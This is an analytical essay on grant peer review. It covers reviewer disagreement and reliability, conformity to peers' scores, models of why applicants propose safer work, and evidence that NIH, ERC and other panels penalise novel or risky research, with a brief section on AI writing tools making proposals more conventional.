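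Differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Differences between applications accounted for 24 per cent, as some divided reviewers more than others. The largest share, 55 per cent, reflects chance or one reviewer's particular reaction to one application. Most of the rest came from one small foundation with twelve reviewers. Correcting every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent.

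Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed roughly 15 per cent more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. Specialists may see difficulties that informed people judge differently, as Boudreau would expect, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. The study can't separate useful differences of opinion from noise, because it doesn't follow what became of the research.

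A single review of a grant application is not very reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between applications, and for one review it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders. The mean of k reviews has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one review. At the Research Council of Norway, r was 0.23 and applications had about 3.5 reviews each, so the panel mean had a reliability of about 0.5. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, depending on the funder.

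With a reliability of 0.5, many proposals near the funding line would change places if different reviewers had read them. Reliable scores can also be inaccurate, because the formula counts any opinion that reviewers share as a real difference between applications. A shared prejudice against a new method would therefore make the scores look more reliable.

### When reviewers see one another's scores

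Averaging works best if the judges first reach their verdicts separately, but many panels then let them discuss those verdicts. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in real grant competitions at an American medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal alone, saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise the original score.

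Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points on scales of eight or nine points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. However, evaluators who had started near the top of the scale could only see lower scores, and those near the bottom could only see higher ones. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.63 down and 0.56 up. The gap reappeared, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when Lane and colleagues compared each of these evaluators' responses across several proposals. Lower scores probably do influence evaluators more than higher ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

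The evaluators' written comments partly explain this. Those who saw lower scores were more likely to reassess the proposal's merits, and they mostly found new weaknesses. Those who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their first judgment. Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores matched those other reviewers had actually given. Evaluators lowered their scores in 40 of these cases, raised them in 14 and left them unchanged in the rest. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

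Lane and colleagues infer that sharing scores among reviewers favours conservative projects, because it rewards having few weaknesses over having great strengths. But they didn't measure how risky or novel the proposals were, or track how the projects turned out. Sharing scores can also improve a verdict, if it leads a reviewer to look again and find a real flaw.

Panel meetings don't seem to rescue divisive proposals either. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 applications to a European Union research programme. Three reviewers scored each application separately and then met to agree on a score. The agreed score closely tracked the average of the three earlier ones, even where the reviewers had disagreed. In an American study by Carpenter and colleagues, panel discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely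 funding line, more often below it than above it.

### Would scientists choose the average themselves?

NIH ranks proposals mainly by the panel's average score, but the scientists it funds would also give some weight to disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 of these scientists to rank real project abstracts for funding. Each abstract came with scores from thirty invented reviewers, the average score and a measure of the spread.

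The scientists cared most about the average score, but between two projects with the same average, they tended to prefer the one that had divided its reviewers more. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) was 1 higher. Proposal B in the earlier example has a variance of about 7.4. If the same trade-off held on a ten-point scale, its average of 6.8 would count as about 7.5, and it would beat Proposal A.

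The preference for disagreement was stronger among scientists whose own research was closer to the project, and almost absent among those furthest from it. It also depended on the budget. In a separate experiment with 250 scientists, people who had to cut a project tended to drop one with more disagreement than those they kept, while people who could add a project showed no preference for disagreement. Carson and colleagues estimate that using the close experts' preferences would change about 10 per cent of the projects funded, and using everybody's would change about 5 per cent.

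Carson and colleagues, unlike Lane and colleagues, found that bad scores counted no more than good ones. The difference in tasks may explain this. Lane's evaluators had to decide whether to change their own verdicts, and a harsher score from a colleague may have made them worry that they had missed something. Carson's scientists read thirty scores for a project they had not reviewed, so they had no earlier opinion to reconsider.

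Carson and colleagues measured scientists' preferences but didn't test whether those preferences lead to better research. Only about 9 per cent of the people they contacted for the two experiments finished, no money was at stake, and the respondents also apply for grants. Because NIH would not release individual reviewers' scores, Carson and colleagues couldn't check whether the divisive projects it had funded turned out better.

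### Does a lone supporter know something the average hides?

If reviewers' errors are independent, equally large on average and follow a bell curve, the panel mean contains all the information the scores hold about a proposal's quality. A score far above the others is then just a large error. A lone supporter deserves extra attention only if some reviewers judge certain proposals better than others do.

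Suppose one of five reviewers has used a new technique and the others haven't, and the variance of her errors is a quarter of theirs. The best estimate then gives her score as much weight as the other four together. If she gives a proposal 10 and the others each give it 5, the plain average is 6 but the weighted average is 7.5. A panel can use these weights only if it knows who the expert is. A golden ticket avoids this problem by letting reviewers decide for themselves when they know better, but an overconfident reviewer can use it too.

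Earlier evidence on whether disagreement signals value is mixed. Barnett and colleagues found no link between reviewers' disagreement and citations among 227 funded biology projects, but their sample would be missing most proposals with a single enthusiast, because those would have failed to win funding. Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that had divided reviewers, and the projects they chose showed no significant loss in short-term performance. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of novelty either. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

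Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided the problem of missing rejections by using the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The data cover 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang imagined that the conference could accept 10 per cent more papers each year, and compared several ways of choosing them by the papers' citation percentiles, meaning their rank among that year's submissions by citations over about two years.

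| How to choose the extra papers | Citation percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Lone support here is the gap between a paper's best and second-best scores, statistically adjusted for its panel mean and number of reviewers. Papers picked by panel mean ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those with the strongest lone support (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Picking by lone support did about as well as drawing papers at random. Picking by the highest single score worked almost as well as picking by the panel mean, but only because papers with one very high score usually have a high average too. The highest score's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

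Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same mean score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had any reviewer score above the conference's approximate acceptance line. Across the 698 pairs with known citations, the difference was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

These results are evidence that a consensus filter can tell good ideas from bad ones. Even among papers the conference had rejected, those with higher average scores tended to receive more citations. The advantage was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the filter itself may have caused part of it. A rejected paper with good scores is more likely to get into another conference with similar reviewers, and acceptance there may bring it citations whatever its merit. Any error the field shares would also affect citations.

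Disagreement did 3.0 points better than lone support, but not clearly better than a lottery over the full period. It beat the lottery by 3.6 points over a three-year citation window, which covers only papers up to 2022. An earlier analysis of the same conference by Xie and colleagues found that papers with inconsistent reviews collected more citations, even among rejected papers. Any signal from disagreement is weaker than the signal from the average score, and it is not clear that it comes from the enthusiastic reviewers.

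Wang's rule ignores whether the rest of the panel thought a paper nearly good enough or hopeless, whereas a reviewer with one golden ticket could use it on a paper just below the line. Having only one ticket may also make her think harder about which submission she believes in most, something her ordinary scores don't record. A funder would need to track what happens when reviewers use real tickets to find out whether this helps.

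Judging is also easier at a machine-learning conference than on a grant panel. Reviewers read finished papers, and researchers can still post rejected papers online, where others may cite them within months. A specialist's private knowledge may count for more in proposal review. Wang couldn't find citation records for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers. The panel mean still did best under three assumptions about those papers, but without any assumption the data can't rule out a large advantage for lone support.

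Average citation percentiles also can't show whether lone supporters find the rare great paper that would justify many failures. Wang's lone-support rule picked 686 papers, 455 of them with known citations. If one of those 455 had founded a new field and moved from the 90th percentile to the 100th, the average would have risen by only about 0.02 points.

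## Why do scientists propose safer work than they would choose?

A scientist who applies for a grant has to interest reviewers in an idea before she has tested it. If they think the idea is almost certainly wrong, they will see little point in testing it, however confident she is. Reviewers of a finished paper can see the result, which may surprise them. Applicants who understand this difference may leave their boldest ideas out of their applications.

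### Whose expectations count

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, model this difference. Scientists in the model value a result by how much it changes beliefs. The value of an experiment that hasn't been run is the average change in belief across its possible results, weighted by how probable each result is. This value depends on whose probabilities are used.

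An author who wants to publish uses her own beliefs to judge how likely each possible result is, but she values a result by how much it would change her peers' beliefs, because they will referee the paper. A grant panel uses its own beliefs to judge how likely each result is.

Suppose a scientist thinks a new claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, her peers give it 5 per cent, and an experiment would settle the question. The result will raise her peers' belief by 95 percentage points if the claim is true and lower it by 5 points if it is false.

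- The peers expect a shift of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.
- The author expects a shift of 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68.

She could instead propose a safe question, where her peers think yes and no are equally likely. Either answer would then move their belief by 0.5. The panel values the safe question about five times as highly as the new claim, so if she needs the panel's money, she will propose the safe question even though she would rather test the claim.

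Gross and Bergstrom's measure gives the same order. They use the Brier score, the square of a forecaster's error, and value a result by how much it improves the forecast. For a claim that is either true or false, this equals the square of the change in belief. The new claim is worth 0.0475 to the panel and 0.6325 to its author, and the safe question is worth 0.25 to both.

A "safe" question here is one that is safe to propose, and peers are completely unsure of its answer. The model therefore explains why applicants avoid claims their peers find implausible, but not why they would propose work whose outcome everyone can already guess.

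### When the experiment is not decisive

Few experiments settle a question, so the table compares a decisive test with one that gives the right answer nine times in ten. In every row, the author gives the claim a 70 per cent chance of being true. The other figures are expected shifts in the peers' belief.

| Peers' belief in the claim | Decisive test, by the peers' odds | Decisive test, by the author's odds | Nine-in-ten test, by the peers' odds | Nine-in-ten test, by the author's odds |
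|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 35% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The peers prefer the even-odds question with either test. With a decisive test, the author does best with the claim her peers believe least. With the weaker test, she does best with a claim they find somewhat doubtful. She gives up on the 5 per cent claim herself, because her peers would suspect an error in a positive result and raise their belief only to 32 per cent.

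Gross and Bergstrom found the same pattern with noisy data. An author who hopes to publish avoids questions that her field considers nearly settled, even if she strongly disagrees. Review of finished results therefore gives her more freedom than review of proposals, but only where the evidence can be strong. Physicists in 1947 had Lord Rayleigh's finished result on hydrogen atoms to judge, but they ignored it and didn't think it worth repeating.

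This also affects Registered Reports, a popular reform in which a journal reviews the design of a study and agrees to publish it whatever the outcome, which removes the temptation to massage the data. Gross and Bergstrom expect such journals to attract the same cautious questions as grant panels, because referees must again judge a study without seeing its results. They don't conclude that the scheme is a mistake, and they cite an early analysis in which Registered Reports compared well with ordinary papers.

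### Is the panel making a mistake?

The author may be overconfident. Gross and Bergstrom deliberately do not judge whose beliefs are correct. They describe what each kind of review encourages without claiming that one is better for science.

Suppose a funder paid for decisive tests of many claims like the one in the example. If only 5 per cent were true, the average shift in belief would be 0.095, and the panel would be right to prefer the safe question. If half were true, the new claims would shift belief as much as the safe question does. On Gross and Bergstrom's measure, 27.5 per cent would be enough, because squaring the shifts gives extra weight to large ones. The funder could learn the true share only by running some of these tests, and its panel will not recommend them.

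The members of this panel judge by their honest beliefs, and none of them dislikes new ideas. A golden ticket would help the author only if one of them shared her view of the claim.

### Experiments that would end a dispute

Reviewers can value an experiment by how much they expect to learn from it themselves or by how much they expect their field to learn. Gross and Bergstrom show the difference with a definitive test for life on Mars. In their example, 70 per cent of researchers are convinced that there is none and 30 per cent are equally convinced that there is. A researcher gains 1 from learning that they were wrong and nothing from learning that they were right.

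If reviewers consider only their own learning, they all value the test at zero, since each is sure of the answer. If they consider the field's learning, those who don't believe in Martian life value it at 0.3, because they expect it to correct 30 per cent of their colleagues. Believers value it at 0.7. The average across all reviewers is 0.42.

Less extreme disagreements work in the same way. Suppose half a field gives a claim a 10 per cent chance and the other half gives it 90 per cent. On the squared measure, a decisive test is worth 0.09 to reviewers who think of themselves and 0.41 to reviewers who think of the field. If everyone thinks the odds are even, the test is worth 0.25 to both kinds of reviewer. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, for decisive experiments in general, more disagreement around the same average belief lowers the value to reviewers who think of themselves and raises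 it to those who think of the field.

A panel of the first kind will therefore turn down experiments that could end a controversy, and applicants will stop proposing them. Gross and Bergstrom say that funders often don't tell reviewers which way to judge. They suspect that reviewers far from a topic don't know who in the field believes what, and so think mainly of their own beliefs. This fits Carson and colleagues' finding that the scientists closest to a project gave the most credit for disagreement among its reviewers.

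### The demand for preliminary results

An applicant can try to persuade the panel before it votes. To raise reviewers' belief in her claim from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, she needs evidence that is nineteen times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She usually needs the grant to collect that evidence.

In the model, an applicant should stop gathering preliminary evidence once reviewers think her claim is as likely to be true as false. Reviewers who are 95 per cent sure of a claim expect to learn as little from testing it as reviewers who are 95 per cent sure it is wrong. But the newsletter of the Good Science Project quotes guidance telling real applicants that preliminary data should convince reviewers of "a high likelihood of success". The guidance also says that applicants should include such data even where the rules don't require them, because those who do tend to win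 funding more often. The newsletter also reports accounts of scientists who stagger their applications so that NIH pays for work already well under way.

When reviewers ask for evidence that a project will succeed, they may mean that the method will work or that the hypothesis will prove correct. Asking for evidence that the method will work protects public money without requiring scientists to know the result in advance. But if reviewers want evidence that the hypothesis is correct, scientists need most of the answer before they can get funding to look for it.

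Judging proposals on feasibility favours subjects that somebody has already studied. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two imaginary projects on news systems that use AI. One concerns a language with few speakers, no dataset and no agreed measure of success, so its first year might be spent making the research possible. The other concerns a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing this way, nobody will build the dataset for the first language. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would remove.

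In describing its New Innovator Award, NIH acknowledges that many new investigators have exceptionally innovative ideas but lack the preliminary data they need to do well in its traditional review. A funding call from NIH (2025) forbids preliminary data and requires applicants to describe how the project changes the direction of their research. The ban helps applicants who can't afford a pilot study, but it doesn't improve reviewers' opinion of an idea they find implausible.

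### The price of a bold application

Applications take so much time that even a mild suspicion that panels dislike bold ideas can put scientists off proposing them. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, report that scientists say they spend about 25 to 50 days writing one proposal. Funders typically accept 10 to 25 per cent of proposals, so applicants spend between 100 and 500 days of work for each grant awarded. Suppose a proposal takes 40 days, and a scientist thinks a conventional one has a 20 per cent chance of success and a bold one 10 per cent. She would expect to spend 200 days for each conventional grant she wins and 400 for each bold one, which would push her towards conventional proposals even if she were wrong about the panel.

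Schweiger and colleagues think that researchers may propose safer work than they would choose, but call for more evidence on whether competition discourages risky work. Ideas that researchers hold back never appear among the rejected applications, which can make a panel look fairer than it is. If scientists submit a bold idea only when the case for it is unusually strong, bold and conventional proposals may win equally often even though the panel holds bold ones to a higher standard.

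Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, give a reason for caution besides a panel's disapproval. A funder usually can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the scientist didn't work hard. If the funder rewards only results, scientists work hard but choose projects that are likely to produce something. If it rewards failures too, it protects people who take risks along with people who do very little. The problem would remain even if the reviewers and the applicant agreed on how likely each outcome was.

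Caution can spread among scientists without anyone deciding to be cautious. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which research habits that earn more credit become more common over many rounds. Laboratories that take risks succeed less often, so their habits tend to die out unless the rewards for a risky success are large. Scientists selected this way might sincerely prefer safe work, in which case freeing them from grant panels would change little.

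### What scientists say they would do with more freedom

The survey most often quoted on this point, run by Fast Grants, suggests that many scientists would change their research a great deal if they could choose it freely. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in April 2020 as an emergency programme to fund COVID-19 research. Applications took half an hour, and the first decisions came within 48 hours. At least three reviewers read each successful application, but only one or two had to be enthusiastic.

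*What we learned doing fast grants* (a16z, 2021) reports what grant recipients said they would do if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Of these recipients, 78 per cent would change their research programme "a lot", 81 per cent would make it more ambitious, and 62 per cent would work outside their usual field. In addition, 44 per cent would pursue more hypotheses that other people think unlikely, the kind of work that Gross and Bergstrom expect proposal review to discourage. The three founders of Fast Grants conclude that modern science is cautious because of the funding system, not the scientists.

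The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a *Nature* news article, reports that 81 people answered the question, while the programme had made about 260 grants. The article describes the funding on offer as permanent as well as unconstrained, so some respondents may have been attracted by the security as much as the freedom. Nobody had to give anything up to answer "a lot", and people tend to think of their own unfunded ideas as ambitious.

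Still, applicants had to run their own laboratories and already be working on COVID-19, and a large share of the grants went to people at leading universities. If scientists who do well under the present system feel constrained by it, others probably do too. But the survey doesn't show whether the work they would rather do is any better. Donna Ginther, an economist quoted in the *Nature* article, says that public funders are cautious because they are spending taxpayers' money and have much less tolerance for failure.

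### AI writing tools and the familiar proposal

Tools that help applicants write what reviewers expect may make proposals even safer. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined about 5,700 confidential applications to NIH and NSF from two American universities and about 131,000 public summaries of funded projects. The researchers used word choice to estimate how much of each summary a language model had written, and measured how close its topic was to those of projects the same agency had funded the year before.

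The more AI a scientist appeared to have used on a project, the more the project resembled recently funded work, even compared with the same scientist's other projects. Funded projects with high AI use were about five percentile points less distinctive than those with low use at NSF, and about four points less distinctive at NIH. Writing style doesn't seem to explain this, because the measure hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite old summaries. NIH applications with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding, but there was no such link at NSF. Scientists may use AI more for projects that were already conventional, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused the difference.

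Trattner and LaRosa also worry that when anyone can produce polished prose, reviewers learn less from it and may rely more on preliminary results and past grants. That would make it even harder to start on an unstudied question.

AI may also weaken results review, the kind of review that gives authors more room to back their own judgment. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who write papers either to please reviewers or to explore, and reviewers who either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Papers written to please take less effort to produce and add to the reviewers' workload. Tired reviewers rely more on superficial signs, which makes writing to please more rewarding. The community can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploration and careful review and the other with neither.

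In Liu and colleagues' main example, journals accept 65 per cent of papers in both states, but the scientific value of those papers falls from 0.65 in the first state to 0.39 in the second, so a count of publications would not reveal the loss. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can return the community to the first state if it lasts long enough for the new habits to sustain themselves. Liu and colleagues chose the example's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They assumed that a paper written to please reviewers is worth 60 per cent as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 20 per cent more than an exploratory one, the second state would be better.

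## Do grant panels mark down novel and risky proposals?

Grant panels probably give lower scores to proposals that depart very far from existing research, and NIH is less likely to renew its riskier grants. Reviewers seem to welcome smaller departures. It is harder to say whether they are wrong to mark down the boldest work, because researchers can seldom measure a proposal's quality independently of the reviewers' own scientific community.

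### A competition without names

Scientists who keep bold ideas out of their applications are guessing how reviewers would react. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) observed those reactions in a real grant competition at an American medical school, which sought new approaches to diseases of the hormone system. Each applicant, working alone, described an idea in about six pages. The twelve best entries won $2,500 each and shaped a second round that offered $1 million in research grants.

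The school received 150 proposals and recruited 142 of its own researchers to judge them. Some had published on these diseases, some had only co-authored papers with people who had, and some had no connection with the subject. Each scored the likely impact of fifteen randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores, or about fourteen per proposal. Reviewers didn't know who the applicants or the other reviewers were, and applicants didn't know who was judging them.

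A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. Boudreau and colleagues measured a reviewer's intellectual distance from a proposal by how little its keywords overlapped with those of the reviewer's own papers. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research.

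Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. That is a large difference, given that the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the mean) was 2.6. Reviewers were assigned at random, so closeness probably caused the difference. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the proposals moved by an average of 32 places. Some of that movement must be noise, because rankings based on fewer reviewers are less stable.

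Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws, while all reviewers can see a proposal's merits. Their results did not fit two other explanations. If reviewers were protecting their own work from competitors, they should have been hardest on highly novel proposals close to that work. If unfamiliarity only made judgments less precise, scores from reviewers less familiar with the topic should have varied more around the same average.

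These reviewers seem to do the opposite of the evaluators in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, who favour their own school. But scientists who work on the same topic may support rival theories, so a reviewer who is harsh about work close to her own may still favour her own school.

To study novelty, Boudreau and colleagues used 689 of the 2,130 scores, all for proposals from within the university, because they had detailed information about those applicants. A straight-line fit put the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. But scores rose with novelty at first and fell sharply only among the most novel fifth.

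The 689 scores cover only about fifty proposals, at fourteen scores each. If novelty was evenly spread among them, the fall in scores depends on about ten proposals. Extra reviewers make the average score for each of those ten more precise, but ten is still a small sample of highly novel research.

### Could the most novel proposals have been worse?

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomize a proposal's novelty. They had to compare different proposals and control for other differences, including the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and the number of references and figures. The result did not change when they added more measures of the applicants' records, so they think it unlikely that some feature unrelated to novelty explains the low scores.

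Highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. Two topics may never have appeared together because nobody has thought of the connection, or because there isn't one. If there usually isn't one, a reviewer who scored most such proposals low would be right about most of them. Finding out would require carrying out the proposals that reviewers disliked as well as the ones they liked.

Boudreau and colleagues offer one argument against the explanation that novel proposals score lower because they are worse. Novel research produces both more great successes and more failures, so if reviewers were judging true quality, their scores should have varied more for novel proposals than for others, but they did not. This argument is weak, because reviewers can all recognise that novel proposals are risky and agree that they will do badly on average. It also assumes that reviewers can tell which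 novel ideas will succeed, which Boudreau and colleagues doubt.

The lack of disagreement also matters for the choice of voting rule. Reviewers in this competition simply scored the most novel proposals lower, whereas Carson and colleagues expect reviewers to agree less often that a novel idea is excellent. Few reviewers may have been enthusiastic enough about the most novel proposals to use a golden ticket on them.

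### What happens to risky grants at renewal

NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, lasts several years, after which the scientist can compete to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 such funding periods between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed about 45 per cent of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to the applications, so they estimated how risky each project was from the papers it produced in its first funding period.

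They used four measures because no single one captures every kind of risk. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the renewal rate was for the safest 10% and the riskiest 10% of grants than for the middle 80%. The last column gives the gap between the safest and riskiest groups.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes: the distance between the citation ranks of the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
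| Disruption: how far later authors cited its most disruptive paper without citing that paper's sources | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting: the share of keyword pairs that were new to the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out: the share of keyword pairs that no comparable NIH grant used | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest grants gained more in renewal rate than the riskiest lost. For disruption, the high renewal rate of the safest grants accounts for four-fifths of the gap, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than those just below them. NIH panels therefore seem to reward safe work at least as much as they punish risky work.

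Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants that had similar investigators, institutions and review panels. When they also controlled for the number and quality of papers from each grant, some of the gaps in renewal rates between riskier and less risky grants shrank, but none disappeared. They estimate that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain the results away. They still claim only that risk is associated with lower renewal rates, not that it causes them.

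Some scientists may not have applied for renewal. In 2015, NIH funded 34.5 per cent of renewal applications, close to the 35.9 per cent of grants in the sample that won renewal that year, which suggests that most holders do apply. Investigators whose original proposals had announced a change of direction faced about the same penalty for pivoting as those whose proposals had not, so panels were not simply punishing scientists for straying from their plans.

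The main difficulty is that the measures describe how projects turned out. A grant scores high on extreme outcomes if one of its papers did very well and another did very badly. A panel that declines to renew it may be reacting to the weak paper, which could come from a risky experiment or a careless one. Gross and Bergstrom pointed out that funders usually can't tell these apart. In a later version of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice that scientists make before they know the outcome. This is closer to the everyday meaning of risk, but they still have to assume that the choice can be inferred from the resulting papers.

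Grants whose papers used more new combinations of keywords, a measure of novelty, were more likely to win renewal, and the benefit was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty hardly changed the penalty for risk. A funder that rewards novelty to encourage risky research may therefore get more novel projects without getting riskier ones.

### Is the penalty for risk too large?

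Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that NIH is too cautious, though caution with public money can be reasonable. First, a funder gains most from exploring where it knows least, so it should tolerate more risk from newcomers and in unfamiliar areas. But the penalty was larger for investigators on their first major grant and for those early in their careers. It was also larger for more novel research, though clearly so on only two of the four measures, and the later version of the paper describes the penalty as one that "tends to be sharper" for such research.

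The larger penalty for newcomers may just be sensible learning. Reviewers have little other evidence about a newcomer, so one disappointing grant would change their opinion of her more than their opinion of a scientist they have followed for thirty years, even if they judged both by the same standard. This could still be a poor policy, because newcomers who lose their grants may never get the chance to show that they were unlucky.

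The second reason comes from a test that economists use to detect discrimination in hiring. If an employer demands more from one group, the members of that group who are hired should perform better than their colleagues. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that among grants NIH had renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often. This suggests that NIH held riskier grants to a higher standard.

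The test would be more convincing if it covered only grants that barely won renewal. A few outstanding successes can raise the average of the risky grants even if panels applied the same standard to every application. The result also reversed for extreme outcomes after Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for productivity in the first funding period. Patents also capture practical uses much better than theoretical advances.

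Every project in the data had already won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the full penalty is probably larger, because the first panel may have rejected the riskiest proposals. They could not check this because they did not have the rejected applications. Azoulay (2023) has proposed that NIH use its records of all applications to find out whether the penalty appears at the first application.

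### A funder that asked for risk

Some funders invite bold proposals. The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to support what it called high-risk, high-gain research, with five-year grants averaging about two million euros. Its council told panel members about this aim but left them free to choose. One panel member, however, later advised applicants in an interview, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

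Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined about 8,700 applications from the first seven years of the European Research Council. They could not read the proposals, so they judged novelty from the papers that applicants had published in the previous five years. A paper counted as highly novel if it was in the top 1 per cent of its field for citing pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before, with pairs from distant subjects given more weight. About 14 per cent of applicants had at least one such paper.

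In the raw figures, applicants with highly novel papers were about as successful as everybody else. Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty when they compared applicants with similar records. The raw figures did not show it because applicants with highly novel papers were also more likely to have a paper among the most-cited 1 per cent, which greatly improved their chances. If an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10 per cent chance of a grant, the estimates imply roughly these chances for otherwise similar applicants.

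| Applicant's earlier papers | No highly novel paper | At least one highly novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| No top-cited paper | 10% | 7% |
| At least one top-cited paper | 20% | 15% |

A record of novel papers therefore reduces an applicant's chances by about a quarter to a third, whether or not she also has a highly cited paper. The penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues counted papers in the top 5 per cent for novelty instead of the top 1 per cent. This fits the pattern at the medical school, where only the most novel proposals lost points.

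Veugelers and colleagues emphasise that early-career applicants faced a larger penalty, but the difference is small and well within the margin of error. By their estimates, a 10 per cent chance of funding would fall to about 6.7 per cent for early-career applicants and 7.3 per cent for senior ones.

If citations capture the quality of research, this looks like bias, because the panels treated equally good applicants unequally. If novel papers also take longer to collect citations, applicants with novel records were better than their citation counts indicated, and the true penalty was larger. But the panels read the proposals, which Veugelers and colleagues could not see. Scientists who publish a very unusual paper may write less convincing proposals, for reasons that their citations don't show.

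Early-career applicants who were rejected at the final stage published fewer highly novel papers in the next five years, while the winners published slightly more. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novel work isn't rewarded. A lack of money is another possible explanation, but applicants rejected at the first stage received no money either, and they cut back less. Those rejected at the final stage had come closer to winning, so they had more reason to adjust their work and apply again.

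The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports that the penalty was also larger for applicants outside the top institutions. Its title replaces "risky" with "novel", a useful correction because Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH panels treated novelty and risk in opposite ways.

Studies of other funders mostly found something similar. According to Veugelers and colleagues, scientists with records of novel research were more likely to apply to Swiss and French programmes that sought unconventional work. They were less likely than others to succeed in the Swiss programme and no more likely to succeed in the French one. Studies like these measure the novelty of applicants' past work, so they can't show that a panel disliked the novelty of the proposal itself. An Australian study of more than 18,000 proposals measured the proposals more directly,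 using the research fields that applicants listed for each project. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to win funding, although combining fields isn't the same as being novel.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

A proposal may need a reviewer who understands it well enough to argue for it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers are better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased in favour of them. An earlier draft (Li, 2013) drew on almost 100,000 applications.

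Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Committees with such a reviewer were more favourable to the applicant, but also better at identifying the applications that would do well. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of NIH-funded projects by about 3 per cent, because the loss of expertise would slightly outweigh the reduction in favouritism.

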